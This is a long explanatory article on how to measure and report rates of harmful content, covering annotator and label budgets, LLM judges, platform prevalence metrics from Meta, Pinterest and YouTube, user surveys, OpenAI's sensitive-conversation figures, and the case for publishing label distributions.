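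The same limit applies to language-model judges when they score responses one at a time. On one chatbot benchmark, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that two judges scoring 30 items were as reliable as one judge scoring 77. One judge could not have reached a somewhat higher standard of reliability with any number of items. When judges chose the better of two responses, their disagreement about the systems almost disappeared.

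### Dividing a fixed budget of labels

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology used simulations to study how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and annotators. They simulated human labels and two models' predictions of those labels. Model A's predictions follow the same distribution as the human labels, while model B's contain added errors, so A is better by construction. They then checked which combinations of items (N) and labels per item (K) show A's advantage with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were equally good.

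The models in these simulations serve as judges, so the studies address how to find the better of two labellers rather than how to estimate how often harm occurs.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted their simulation to seven datasets, including toxic comments, hate speech and product reviews. They conclude that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to tell the models apart by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's and people's mean ratings.

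The number of ratings needed depended on the dataset and the amount of added error. At one level of added error, 2,000 ratings were enough for the toxicity data, but the tweets about Brexit needed 100,000. Doubling the added error reduced these numbers to 500 and 10,000. Small differences take far more labels to detect than large ones, so no single number of annotators can be enough for every project.

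Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with up to 500 labels per item, and compared several measures of how well a model matches people. Accuracy compares the majority votes. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers, so it treats a 60–40 split differently from a 90–10 split. These are the smallest budgets that gave a significant result for three of the datasets, with the best K at that budget:

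| Dataset | Labels for accuracy | K | Labels for total variation | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Accuracy works best with few labels per item because taking the majority of many labels hides small errors. Suppose 70% of people call a conversation safe, and model B does so 60% of the time. With enough answers from each, the majority is "safe" for both, so B looks perfectly accurate. Total variation still detects the difference between 60% and 70%, but measuring it takes many labels per item.

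Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They recommend more items for studying majority votes and more annotators for studying the range of opinion. They say the usual three to five annotators per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if a project divides them well between items and annotators.

That figure shouldn't reassure anyone measuring a harmful exposure rate. The designs in the table that worked best for total variation have only six to eight items, which is enough in the simulation because model B's added errors affect every item. So few items would give almost no information about how often harm occurs in ordinary traffic, where a sample of eight views would usually contain none. The best design also depends on the statistical method. For the same three datasets and budgets, Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest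 confidence intervals for total variation with only five to seven labels per item.

### Keeping track of who gave each label

Both of these studies treat each label as if it came from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It uses a multi-level bootstrap, which resamples at more than one level, such as items and annotators, and applies it to DICES-350 in two ways.

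One version drew a set of conversations and then a set of annotators, and kept each annotator's labels on all the chosen conversations, so a strict annotator was strict throughout. The other version drew conversations and then picked labels separately within each one, regardless of who had given them. As a result, strict and lenient annotators averaged out more than they would in a real project.

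With 5,000 labels (125 conversations with 40 labels each), the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the test left out annotator identity and 0.045 when it included it. Both are below 0.05, so the conclusion would be the same. But when the researchers made model B's errors less frequent, the difference was significant with 25,000 labels if the test left out identity, and not significant even with 50,000 if the test included it.

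In the toxicity data, the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for these batches raised the smallest sufficient budget for accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500. The simulated models' answers are resampled human labels, so the exact figures may not apply to real classifiers, but the mistake is in the direction the variance formula predicts.

To avoid the mistake, a project needs persistent annotator identifiers, one code for each person throughout the project. If the codes start again with every batch, nobody can tell that the same strict person labelled several batches. If a dataset has five labels on each of 1,000 items but no identifiers, an outsider can't tell whether the labels came from five people or from 500. With the standard deviations used above, the standard error could be 4.6 points with five people or 1.1 with 500.

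Identifiers also help explain changes over time. If a rate rises after half the team has left, the company can check whether the remaining annotators' own rates rose too. An arbitrary code for each annotator is enough, so the company doesn't have to publish names. Pandita and colleagues point out that public benchmarks often omit such codes, which is why they had few datasets to work with.

### When one label per item works better

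*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The study used nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. Seven translators rated 15 systems for English–German, and six rated 13 for English–Chinese. Three translators rated each translation by marking its errors.

The researchers drew many smaller simulated studies from these ratings and checked whether the studies agreed. They measured agreement with stable ranking probability, the chance that every significant difference in one study points the same way in another. With the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

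Having the same translator judge every system's version of a document also roughly doubled the stability of rankings in the English–German data, compared with assigning translations without such a rule. This fits the argument about cancellation, since a translator who dislikes a certain style will apply that dislike to all the systems. Rescaling each translator's scores to a mean of zero and the same spread generally made rankings more stable too. A project could rescale harm labels this way to rank safeguards, but it couldn't report a harmful exposure rate from the rescaled labels, because every annotator's average would be zero.

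### How far do the studies conflict?

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores, and an average can be estimated well without measuring any single item accurately. If a fixed group of people shares a fixed number of labels equally, the way the labels are spread over items affects only the item term in the variance formula, not the annotator or residual terms. The item term is smallest with one label per item. In the table of ways to allocate 5,000 labels, 50 people therefore give a slightly more precise estimate with one label on each of 5,000 items than with five on each of 1,000.

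The simulations in which large panels worked best mostly used measures that depend on how opinion is divided on each item, which can't be measured with a single label. When Pandita and colleagues used majority-vote accuracy, one or two labels per item usually worked best, consistent with the translation study.

The tasks also differ. Professional translators with a detailed error scheme probably disagree less about individual items than crowdworkers do about offensiveness, so a second rating of each item adds less information. Riley and colleagues compared one rating per item only with two, and they warn that their advice may not apply to non-experts. Their repeated studies also drew on the same six or seven people, so a bias that most of them shared would make the ranking look stable even if it was wrong.

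Neither side has tested its advice on estimating a harmful exposure rate. For a mean flag share, the formula supports labeling many items, with few labels on each and as many different annotators as possible. For a majority rate or a rate curve, each item needs several labels.

### What three to five annotators can support

The mean flag share can be quite precise with only three to five labels per item if the labels come from hundreds of people. In the example with 500 people, the 95% interval is about ±2 points. The estimate applies only to the pool from which the project recruited.

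If the whole project has only five annotators, the interval is much wider. Estimating the annotator variance from just five people also raises the usual multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.8. A measured rate of 25% then has an interval of about ±13 points. With three annotators, the multiplier is 4.3 and the interval runs from about 0% to 50%.

A small team can estimate the rate more precisely if its annotators apply a detailed policy consistently. If training reduced the standard deviation between annotators from ten points to two, the standard error with five people would fall from 4.6 points to 1.4. The team could also report only its own rate, with an interval of about ±2 points, as long as it didn't claim that other annotators would produce the same rate.

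Small teams are more useful for comparisons, if everyone labels both safeguards. Each annotator's labels then give a gap between the two safeguards' rates. If these gaps have a standard deviation of four points across annotators and there are plenty of items, the average gap must exceed about five points to be significant with five annotators, and about ten with three. Unanimity in a small team is limited evidence of a real difference. If each annotator were equally likely to favour either safeguard, three would all favour the same one 25% of the time, and five would do so about 6% of the time.

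Five labels per item give a poor estimate of how many items most people would flag. If every item were like the joke that 40% of people find harmful, the true majority rate would be zero, but random panels of five would give a rate of about 32%. Adding items would reduce the uncertainty around 32% without bringing the estimate closer to zero. A project can check for this error by having several dozen people label a random subset of the items and comparing the resulting majority rate with the rate from five labels.

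## What do the exposure figures published by companies count?

Meta, Pinterest and YouTube each estimate the share of views that go to content breaking the company's own rules. Large platforms sample far more exposures than most academic studies do, so the intervals around their rates are narrow. Surveys that ask users about bad experiences can give percentages hundreds of times higher, but much of that gap comes from counting people instead of views.

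### Meta's prevalence

Meta calls its harmful exposure rate "prevalence". The company records a view when a post appears on a user's screen or when the user clicks to enlarge a photo or video. Teams then label a sample of views as violating or not violating under Meta's policies. They check the whole post, even if the user saw only part of it. If the first picture in an album is harmless and the fifth breaks the rules, a view of the first still counts as violating.

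For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily in places where it expects to find them. For the rarest kinds, it finds too few to estimate a rate and publishes only an upper limit. The metric covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views but leaves out private conversations.

Meta's 95% range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%, accounts for chance in which views are sampled but not for labelling mistakes. To limit those mistakes, Meta may have two people review a sample and a third break any tie, which amounts to a majority vote of three. If Meta reviewed more samples this way, posts that only a minority of reviewers would flag would add less to the rate, even if users saw the same content.

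Changes in labelling have repeatedly moved the published figures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), better training for the people who label samples raised the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to improved measurement and says that actual views had not increased. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives reviewer training and new workflows as the main reason for several more increases, including one in bullying on Facebook. The jump in Instagram's nudity rate in late 2025 had the same explanation.

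The effect of the next change may be harder to isolate. In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The following report put nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% of views, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier, and Meta attributed the drop to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That explanation may well be right, but if AI tools also began labelling the samples during those months, part of the drop could come from the new labels. Meta could check by labelling one sample with both the old and new methods.

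Meta's figures estimate how often people see non-private content that its reviewers, with their current training, consider a violation. The figures can be compared over time only if the labelling has stayed the same.

### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest measures its rate every day and labels most of the sample with a language model. Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would contain few of them. Dobi and colleagues instead give an item a higher chance of selection if it has more views or a higher risk score from Pinterest's safety models. They then weight each sampled item to correct for these unequal chances.

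A simplified example shows how the weighting works. Suppose a day's 1,000,000 views include 10,000 views of high-risk content, 500 of which are violating. The other 990,000 views also include 500 violating ones, so the true rate is 0.1%. A simple random sample of 2,000 views would contain about two violations. If Pinterest drew 1,000 views from each group, it would find about 50 violations in the first group (5%) and usually one or none in the second (0.05% on average). Weighting each group by its share of all views gives

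1% × 5% + 99% × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%

In Pinterest's own data, weighting by risk made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as weighting by views alone.

The method also makes the rate very sensitive to some labelling mistakes. In the example, each sampled view from the first group stands for 10 views, while each one from the second stands for 990. Wrongly labelling a single harmless view from the second group as harmful would add about 0.1 percentage points and nearly double the rate. Dobi and colleagues note that a few heavily weighted items can have a large effect on a day's estimate, and they keep the sampled items so that people can check them.

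The language model receives the content, the policy and a prompt that policy specialists have reviewed. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before Pinterest uses the model for a policy, the model must do well enough on a gold set, a collection of items labelled by specialists. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team repeats the test on new gold sets to see whether the model's labels have drifted.

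On the gold sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. This is good evidence that the model can replace ordinary reviewers if the specialists' reading of the policy is the standard. The comparison doesn't measure how often two specialists would disagree.

Dobi and colleagues report that, in many policy areas, labelling decisions and shifts in what people are viewing change the rate from day to day more than sampling error does. When labelling is the main problem, they say, a larger sample isn't enough, and the team has to improve the prompt and have people check more items. Pinterest keeps its rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can assess the method but not how much harmful content users see.

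### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube defines its violative view rate as the proportion of views that go to videos it should have removed under its Community Guidelines. Reviewers label a sample of viewed videos. The rate excludes spam, and it excludes livestreams until they become on-demand videos. It also excludes videos acceptable only for adults, because YouTube age-restricts them instead of removing them.

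Google warns that the rate will increase if the guidelines expand to cover new kinds of content. This happened in early 2025, when YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling and the rate rose slightly. Videos that the old policy allowed now counted as violations.

In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review commissioned by Google, Barnett (2021) judged the sampling method statistically sound. YouTube sampled thousands of views a day, and its violative view rate for the first quarter of 2021 was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett concluded that there was very little uncertainty about the level of violations.

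That conclusion is justified only for sampling error. Barnett didn't evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions, although he thought their training and supervision made frequent errors unlikely. Even infrequent errors matter when the rate is this low. If reviewers wrongly flagged one harmless video in 5,000, they would add 0.02 percentage points to the rate, twice the margin of error. YouTube states that its confidence intervals don't account for the quality of its raters.

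### Checking a rate from outside

Outsiders usually can't draw a random sample of a platform's views. TrustLab, a company that measures harmful content online, has contractors search for sensitive topics and counts the harmful items among the top five results. At TrustLab's request and with its funding, Resnick, Wu and Park of the University of Michigan assessed whether this kind of metric measures the right thing (validity), whether repeated measurements agree (reliability) and whether a platform could manipulate it (*Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, 2023).

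The search results may lack validity because real users search for other things, or because the platform personalises what they see. To test reliability, the researchers suggest repeating the process with new queries, different searchers and several labels per item. They are also concerned about manipulation like that in the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars turned on their emission controls only during tests. A platform could recognise the contractors' accounts, or remove harmful results from the searches they use. Adding a few new searches each time would help to expose this, because the old searches would return suspiciously less harmful content than the new ones.

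Companies that sample views on their own platforms avoid most of the problems with searches. But they also control the policy and the reviewers' training, so they can lower their rates without having to recognise a tester.

Resnick and colleagues also show that the correct rate depends on what "harmful" means. Suppose half of the items are harmful, 70% of raters flag each harmful item, and 10% flag each harmless one. With one label per item, the measured rate is 40%. If every item is either harmful or not, the correct rate is 50% and the measured rate needs correcting. But if an item's harmfulness is the share of raters who would flag it, the correct rate is 40% and no correction is needed.

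For the first case, they propose working out how often a single label is right from a set of items that each have many labels. Here, 87.5% of flagged items and 25% of unflagged ones are harmful, so the corrected rate is 0.4 × 87.5% + 0.6 × 25% = 50%. Those percentages apply only when half the items are harmful. If 5% were harmful, raters would flag 13% of items, and the same percentages would give a corrected rate of 33%.

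### Asking users what they saw

In the summer of 2021, Meta surveyed a random sample of Instagram users about 22 kinds of bad experience, in a project called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). The survey reached almost 240,000 users, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. According to internal slides from Meta (2024), which became public through a court case, each person answered questions about five of the 22 experiences, picked at random, and said whether each had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had never happened.

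These are some of the results for users aged 13 to 15. The first two come from Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) and the others from Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*:

| Experience on Instagram | Share of users aged 13 to 15 |
| --- | --- |
| Saw nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see | 19% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 8% |
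| Received an unwanted sexual advance | 13% |
| Saw discrimination | 26% |
| Were bullied | 11% |

The survey also found that 51.6% of respondents of all ages had had at least one of their five experiences in the past week. The 22 experiences included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so this figure isn't a rate of harmful exposure.

The table's estimates for teenagers may also be less certain than they appear. In an email about Meta's survey data, Bejar (2023), a former engineering director at the company, gave weekly figures of 24.4% for unwanted advances and 21.8% for bullying among users aged 13 to 15. Both are nearly twice the figures in the table, and it is unclear why.

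### From one view to a week of views

A rate of 0.07% of views and a survey result of 19% of users may look contradictory, but both can be true. Suppose each view has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of every other view. The chance that a person who sees n posts in a week will see at least one harmful one is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n views are harmless. Here are some results:

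| Harmful share of views | 100 views a week | 300 views | 1,000 views | 3,000 views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.07% | 6.8% | 18.9% | 50.4% | 87.8% |
| 0.2% | 18.1% | 45.2% | 86.5% | 99.8% |

With 300 views a week, a rate of 0.07% would expose about 19% of users. A large gap between Instagram's rate and the survey percentage is therefore not in itself evidence that Meta's reviewers and users disagree about harm. The calculation doesn't explain the teenagers' answers about nudity, since the survey is from 2021 and covered one age group, while Instagram's rate of 0.06–0.07% is from 2025 and covers everyone.

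The independence assumption is unrealistic because recommendation systems show people more of what they have already watched, and harassment often targets the same people repeatedly. Suppose 5% of users receive all the harmful views, while everyone still sees 300 posts a week and the overall rate is still 0.07%. Harmful posts then make up 1.4% of what those users see, and nearly all of those users will see at least one in a week. Everyone else will see none, so the share of users exposed falls from 19% to about 5%.

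At 300 views a week and a rate of 0.07%, the average user sees 0.21 harmful posts a week. The share of users exposed that week can't exceed 21%, and it reaches 21% only if every exposed user sees exactly one harmful post. The share can be much smaller if harmful views are concentrated among fewer users.

A company can avoid the assumption by counting exposed users directly. Dobi and colleagues call this "user reach", the fraction of a day's active users who saw at least one violating item. They suggest sampling users and then each user's views, but leave a full method to future work. Labelling errors would need particular attention. If a reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts and checks 300 posts for each user, about 26% of the users who saw nothing harmful will appear to have been exposed.

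### Other reasons for the gap

The survey and the prevalence metric also cover different events. In the BEEF survey, 68.6% of people who had received an unwanted sexual advance said it happened in a direct message. Prevalence excludes direct messages, so changing how reviewers label public posts would not add them to the rate.

The definitions differ too. The survey asked about nudity that people "didn't want to see" and violent images that "bothered" them, and its examples of bullying included being insulted or left out. Meta's reviewers apply policies that, for example, allow harsher criticism of public figures than of private individuals. Bejar describes a misogynistic comment that upset its recipient but was "far from being policy violating". That comment could count as harmful in a survey but would be left out of Meta's prevalence figure, even if the reviewer agreed that it was hurtful.

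People may forget things they scrolled past, which lowers the reported rate, or report something from two weeks ago as if it had happened this week, which raises it. People who have had a bad experience may also be more willing to answer. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition, according to Devdiscourse's *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing*.

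These are good reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages, but they matter less for comparisons. The BEEF survey also included a holdout group of people who hadn't received recent changes to Instagram. Significantly fewer people reported seeing disturbing violence with the changes than without them. Both groups answered the same question about the same period, so memory errors should mostly cancel out.

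Some of the gap probably comes from disagreement about harm. A company could measure how much by showing users a random selection of posts they had seen that day, asking which they found harmful, and having its reviewers label the same posts. The two sets of labels would then cover the same views, and users would have little to remember.

### Prevalence in court

The difference between these measures became a legal issue in New Mexico, where the state sued Meta over harm to young people. Swift (2026) reported in *Meta VP disputes link between social media, teen mental health* that a Meta vice president at the trial disputed testimony that the company's internal research showed a high prevalence of harmful content on Instagram. The judge found that Meta's prevalence reports did not sufficiently disclose the risks to young users (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact,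 Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). The reports were hard to find from Meta's home page and apps, and an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that they weren't a sufficient guide to what teenagers experience.

Lubin also said that the reports assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems". This is only partly right as a criticism of prevalence, because Meta's reviewers decide which sampled views count as violations, so the rate can include content that its detection systems missed. The stronger objection is that the published rate is a global average under Meta's own policies. A parent can't learn from it how often a 14-year-old encounters content about eating disorders, or how often strangers send that child sexual messages. The court cites internal research from 2023, which states that "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults".

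The judge didn't find that Meta had miscalculated its rates. A company can accurately report the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules and still leave users poorly informed about their own risk.

Independent surveys could fill some of this gap. In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026) argue for measuring harms on each platform so that companies have a reason to compete on safety. Haidt and Hancock disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, but both want better data.

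### Sensitive conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI published both per-user and per-message rates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025):

| Signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's figures estimate how often users show signs of distress or dependence, whether ChatGPT responds well or badly, so they aren't harmful exposure rates. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, forecast rates of misbehaviour by ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's figures also can't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, and the signs OpenAI counts in conversations aren't diagnoses.

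The two columns show why the independence assumption needs checking. If the average user sent 25 messages a week and signs of psychosis or mania appeared at random in 0.01% of them, about 0.25% of users would show signs each week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so at that message volume the signs must be concentrated in fewer people. We can't make the same comparison for suicide because the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

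OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations. A new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer responses that they judged undesirable than the older GPT-4o did. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of responses.

That agreement is modest for a yes-or-no judgement. Kappa would be about 0.4 to 0.5 if half of the responses were undesirable, but only about 0.1 to 0.3 if a fifth were. At this level of agreement, counting a response as undesirable when either of two clinicians objects would give a rate 23 to 29 percentage points higher than counting it only when both do. The clinicians' labels are reasonable evidence that the newer model responds better to difficult conversations, but they leave the share of bad responses very uncertain. They also can't be used to estimate how often users receive such responses, because the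 clinicians reviewed selected situations instead of a random sample of ordinary conversations.

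## Should safety claims report a distribution instead of one number?

OpenAI published how often its clinicians agreed, so readers can see how uncertain the labels are. A company could also publish the whole spread of its annotators' judgements. That spread can matter as much as the main rate for harms that people dispute, but it is much less useful for harms that almost everyone recognises.

### One claim, written twice

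Here is an invented safety claim in its usual form:

> With our new filter, only 1% of our chatbot's responses are harmful.

A fuller version might read:

> We sampled 10,000 responses at random, and ten of our 400 annotators labelled each one. A majority flagged 1.0% of responses (95% sampling interval 0.8% to 1.2%). We chose the majority rule before labelling began. At least one annotator flagged 8.0% of responses, at least four flagged 4.0%, and no response was flagged by all ten. On average, annotators under 30 flagged 3.5% of the responses they saw (3.0% to 4.0%), and older annotators flagged 2.3% (1.9% to 2.7%). Three language-model judges given the same instructions flagged between 0.7% and 2.4%. Researchers can apply to see the individual labels.

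Both versions could be accurate, but someone who read only the short one wouldn't learn that annotators objected to eight times as many responses as the headline figure indicates, or that younger annotators objected about 1.5 times as often as older ones.

### What the extra figures show

The shares of responses with at least one, four, six and ten flags are points on the rate curve, so a reader can pick a stricter or looser threshold than the company did. They also help separate mistakes from real objections. If each annotator wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless responses, independently of the others, about 4% of them would get at least one flag, but almost none would get four. Mistakes could therefore explain most of the responses with one to three flags, but not the 4.0% with at least four.

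Rates by annotator group add some information about who objected, which the curve leaves out. They measure how each group judges the same sample, not how much harmful content its members see when they use the product.

A range across judges shows how much the rate depends on the choice of judge, but it can understate how much they disagree about individual responses. The eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared gave overall rates from 3.2% to 6.5%. All eight agreed that 10 of the 1,040 responses were successful attacks, but they disagreed on another 112. The rate therefore has a lower bound of 1.0% (10 ÷ 1,040) if none of the disputed responses count and an upper bound of 11.7% (122 ÷ 1,040) if they all do. These bounds are much further apart than the judges' overall rates because the judges flagged different responses, and those differences partly cancel out in the totals.

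The true rate can still lie outside such bounds, because the evaluators can all be wrong about the same response. They agreed on 928 responses in that study and called ten of them successful attacks. The human annotator called only nine of the 928 successful, so by that person's standard, every evaluator was wrong about at least one. Adding an evaluator can also widen the bounds but never narrow them, so a company that used three evaluators would tend to look more certain than one that used eight.

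If a company releases disaggregated labels (each label listed separately, with a code for the annotator who gave it), outsiders can calculate all of these figures and try other aggregation rules. Few readers will do that, so the company still needs to publish a summary.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of labels

Someone checking a judge against human annotators, or comparing two annotator pools, may want to know how much the labels differ on each item. Majority votes can hide this difference. If 40% of people call a joke harmful, and a judge that labels it many times calls it harmful 10% of the time, the majority label is "not harmful" in both cases.

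The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Here the people's distribution is P = (0.4, 0.6), the judge's is Q = (0.1, 0.9), and the average is M = (0.25, 0.75). We multiply each share by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the matching share in M, then add the results:

P and M: 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.078

Q and M: 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.105

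The divergence is the average of these two numbers, about 0.091. Its square root, about 0.30, is the Jensen–Shannon distance. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no labels.

The Manhattan distance is simpler. It adds up the gaps between the shares, which gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 here. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic, reports that the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, a series of research competitions, use this distance to compare predicted label distributions with real ones.

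Jensen–Shannon and Manhattan distance differ most when almost nobody flags an item. Flag shares of 45% and 55% have a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.09, while 0% and 10% have a distance of 0.23. The Manhattan distance is 0.2 in both cases. Jensen–Shannon distance therefore suits projects where it matters whether nobody flags an item or a few people do.

With only two labels, either distance adds little to the gap in flag shares, which is 30 points for the joke. The distances are more useful with several labels, such as "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". They work less well for severity scales because they ignore the order of the labels. If everyone had rated an item 1, moving a tenth of the ratings to 2 would change the distance as much as moving them to 5.

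Like total variation, these distances need many labels per item. If only five people labelled the joke, the share who flagged it would differ from 40% about 65% of the time, so a judge that correctly estimated 40% would usually appear to be wrong.

A small distance doesn't guarantee an accurate harmful exposure rate either. Suppose one judge's flag shares are 20 points too high on half the items and 20 points too low on the rest, so its mean flag share is exactly right. Another judge's flag shares are 10 points too high on every item. Its average Manhattan distance is half that of the first judge, but its rate is 10 points too high.

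### Disputed harms and clear ones

The best reason to publish a distribution is that the same mean flag share can come from a few responses that everyone condemns or from many that a few people object to, and a single figure doesn't show which. A company should stop the first kind of response, but for the second it should find out who objects and why, and decide whether its policy is right.

Readers may also have good reasons to use different thresholds. A school choosing a chatbot might care about responses that three people in ten find harmful, while a forum for adults might accept them. If a company sees that younger annotators object more often, it can check which responses they object to and whether younger users see more of them.

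When people hold firm but different standards, an average may match nobody's view. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an example from mental health, where experts rated AI responses on a five-point scale. One expert gave 332 of 360 responses a 2 for keeping appropriate boundaries, while another's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. The paper attributes this to fundamentally different standards. That may be right, though the first expert may also have found the scale hard to use. Either way, averaging the scores would hide how differently the two experts used the scale.

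Such disagreements are common for complex or contested harms, such as stereotyping and hate speech, which Feffer and colleagues (cited by Chouldechova and colleagues) call "dissentive risks." But the topic alone doesn't determine whether people will agree about an item. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that prompts about self-harm, child harm and crime tended to get higher harm ratings. Yet one of their examples of high disagreement is a prompt asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

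Almost everyone agrees about some other harms. For example, a chatbot shouldn't give working instructions for a nerve agent, though only specialists can tell whether the instructions would work. If one annotator in ten flags a recipe because only that annotator is a chemist, a flag share of 10% is misleading. The company should report one rate, based on specialists' labels, with an estimate of their errors. If the specialists find no harmful responses among 10,000, and we assume they missed none, the company can report an upper limit of about 0.03% (3 ÷ 10,000) instead of zero.

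Companies should therefore report different types of harm separately. In Zhang's test of judge prompts, for example, readers could have seen that the rates for other harms were fairly stable if copyright had been reported separately.

### Objections to publishing distributions

A curve alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a product, but a company can keep the curve and add a decision rule. In the invented example, it might release the chatbot only if fewer than 2% of responses are flagged by a majority of annotators and fewer than 5% are flagged by at least four. The chatbot would pass, since those rates are 1.0% and 4.0%.

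*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark, recommends keeping the measurements separate from the decision. Combining the measurements into one score requires choosing how bad a missed harm is compared with a wrongful block and assuming how common unsafe content is. The paper leaves those choices to whoever is responsible for a particular deployment and argues that these choices need their own justification.

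Similarly, under the European Union's code of practice for advanced general-purpose AI, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers first estimate each risk and may express the estimate as a probability distribution. They then use the criteria in their safety framework to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

Reporting a distribution works less well for enforcement. A company that could face a fine needs to know beforehand which threshold applies, so a regulator has to choose one. The rest of the curve can still help the regulator judge whether that threshold is sensible, but it shouldn't determine the penalty.

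When a written policy supplies one standard, it would be wrong to present annotators' mistakes in applying it as equally valid opinions. A company that claims only that its responses follow its policy can reasonably publish one main rate, along with how often its annotators disagreed about items that at least one of them flagged. If it claims that the responses are harmless, people who reject the policy's definition of harm have a reason to want the fuller figures.

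Rates for small groups are noisy, and testing many groups makes false alarms likely. Suppose a company tests ten groups, none of which differs from other annotators. At the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰), if the tests are independent. It can limit both problems by naming a few groups in advance, recruiting enough people from each and publishing intervals. Leaving out groups that are too small makes the figures more reliable, but it may exclude the people who face the most abuse. A separate study that recruits more members of those groups would give a better estimate than a rate based on three people.

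Detailed data about annotators can also identify them. Li and colleagues, for example, recorded 31 traits and psychological measures for each of their 100 annotators. Two genders, four age bands, five ethnic groups and four levels of education alone would make 160 combinations, so many of 100 annotators would have a profile that no one else shared. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part might be able to find that person's answers about sexual content or self-harm.

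A company can reduce this risk by publishing labels with arbitrary codes for annotators, leaving out their personal profiles, and reporting demographic results only as group totals. Researchers who need the profiles could see them under a confidentiality agreement. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends different levels of access for the public, trusted bodies and developers. The post is about dangerous test material, but the same arrangement could protect annotators.

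Companies could also misuse the extra figures. With three thresholds, two definitions of harm and four judges, a company has 24 rates and can advertise the lowest. But a company that publishes only one figure can also pick the lowest in private, and readers then have no other results to compare it with.

The best protection is preregistration, which means fixing the main figure, the threshold, the groups and the judges before anyone sees the labels. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, describes preregistration as good practice for AI evaluations. Under this practice, the evaluators agree on the experiments and a draft of the report before they set up the model for testing. An outside body should keep a dated copy of the plan, because a company could otherwise write it after looking at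 the results. A company could still choose a lenient definition of harm at the start, but outsiders could see when it made the choice.

### What benchmarks report

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only measure was a share of yes-or-no outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. Although 94% acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, most gave a single estimate without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

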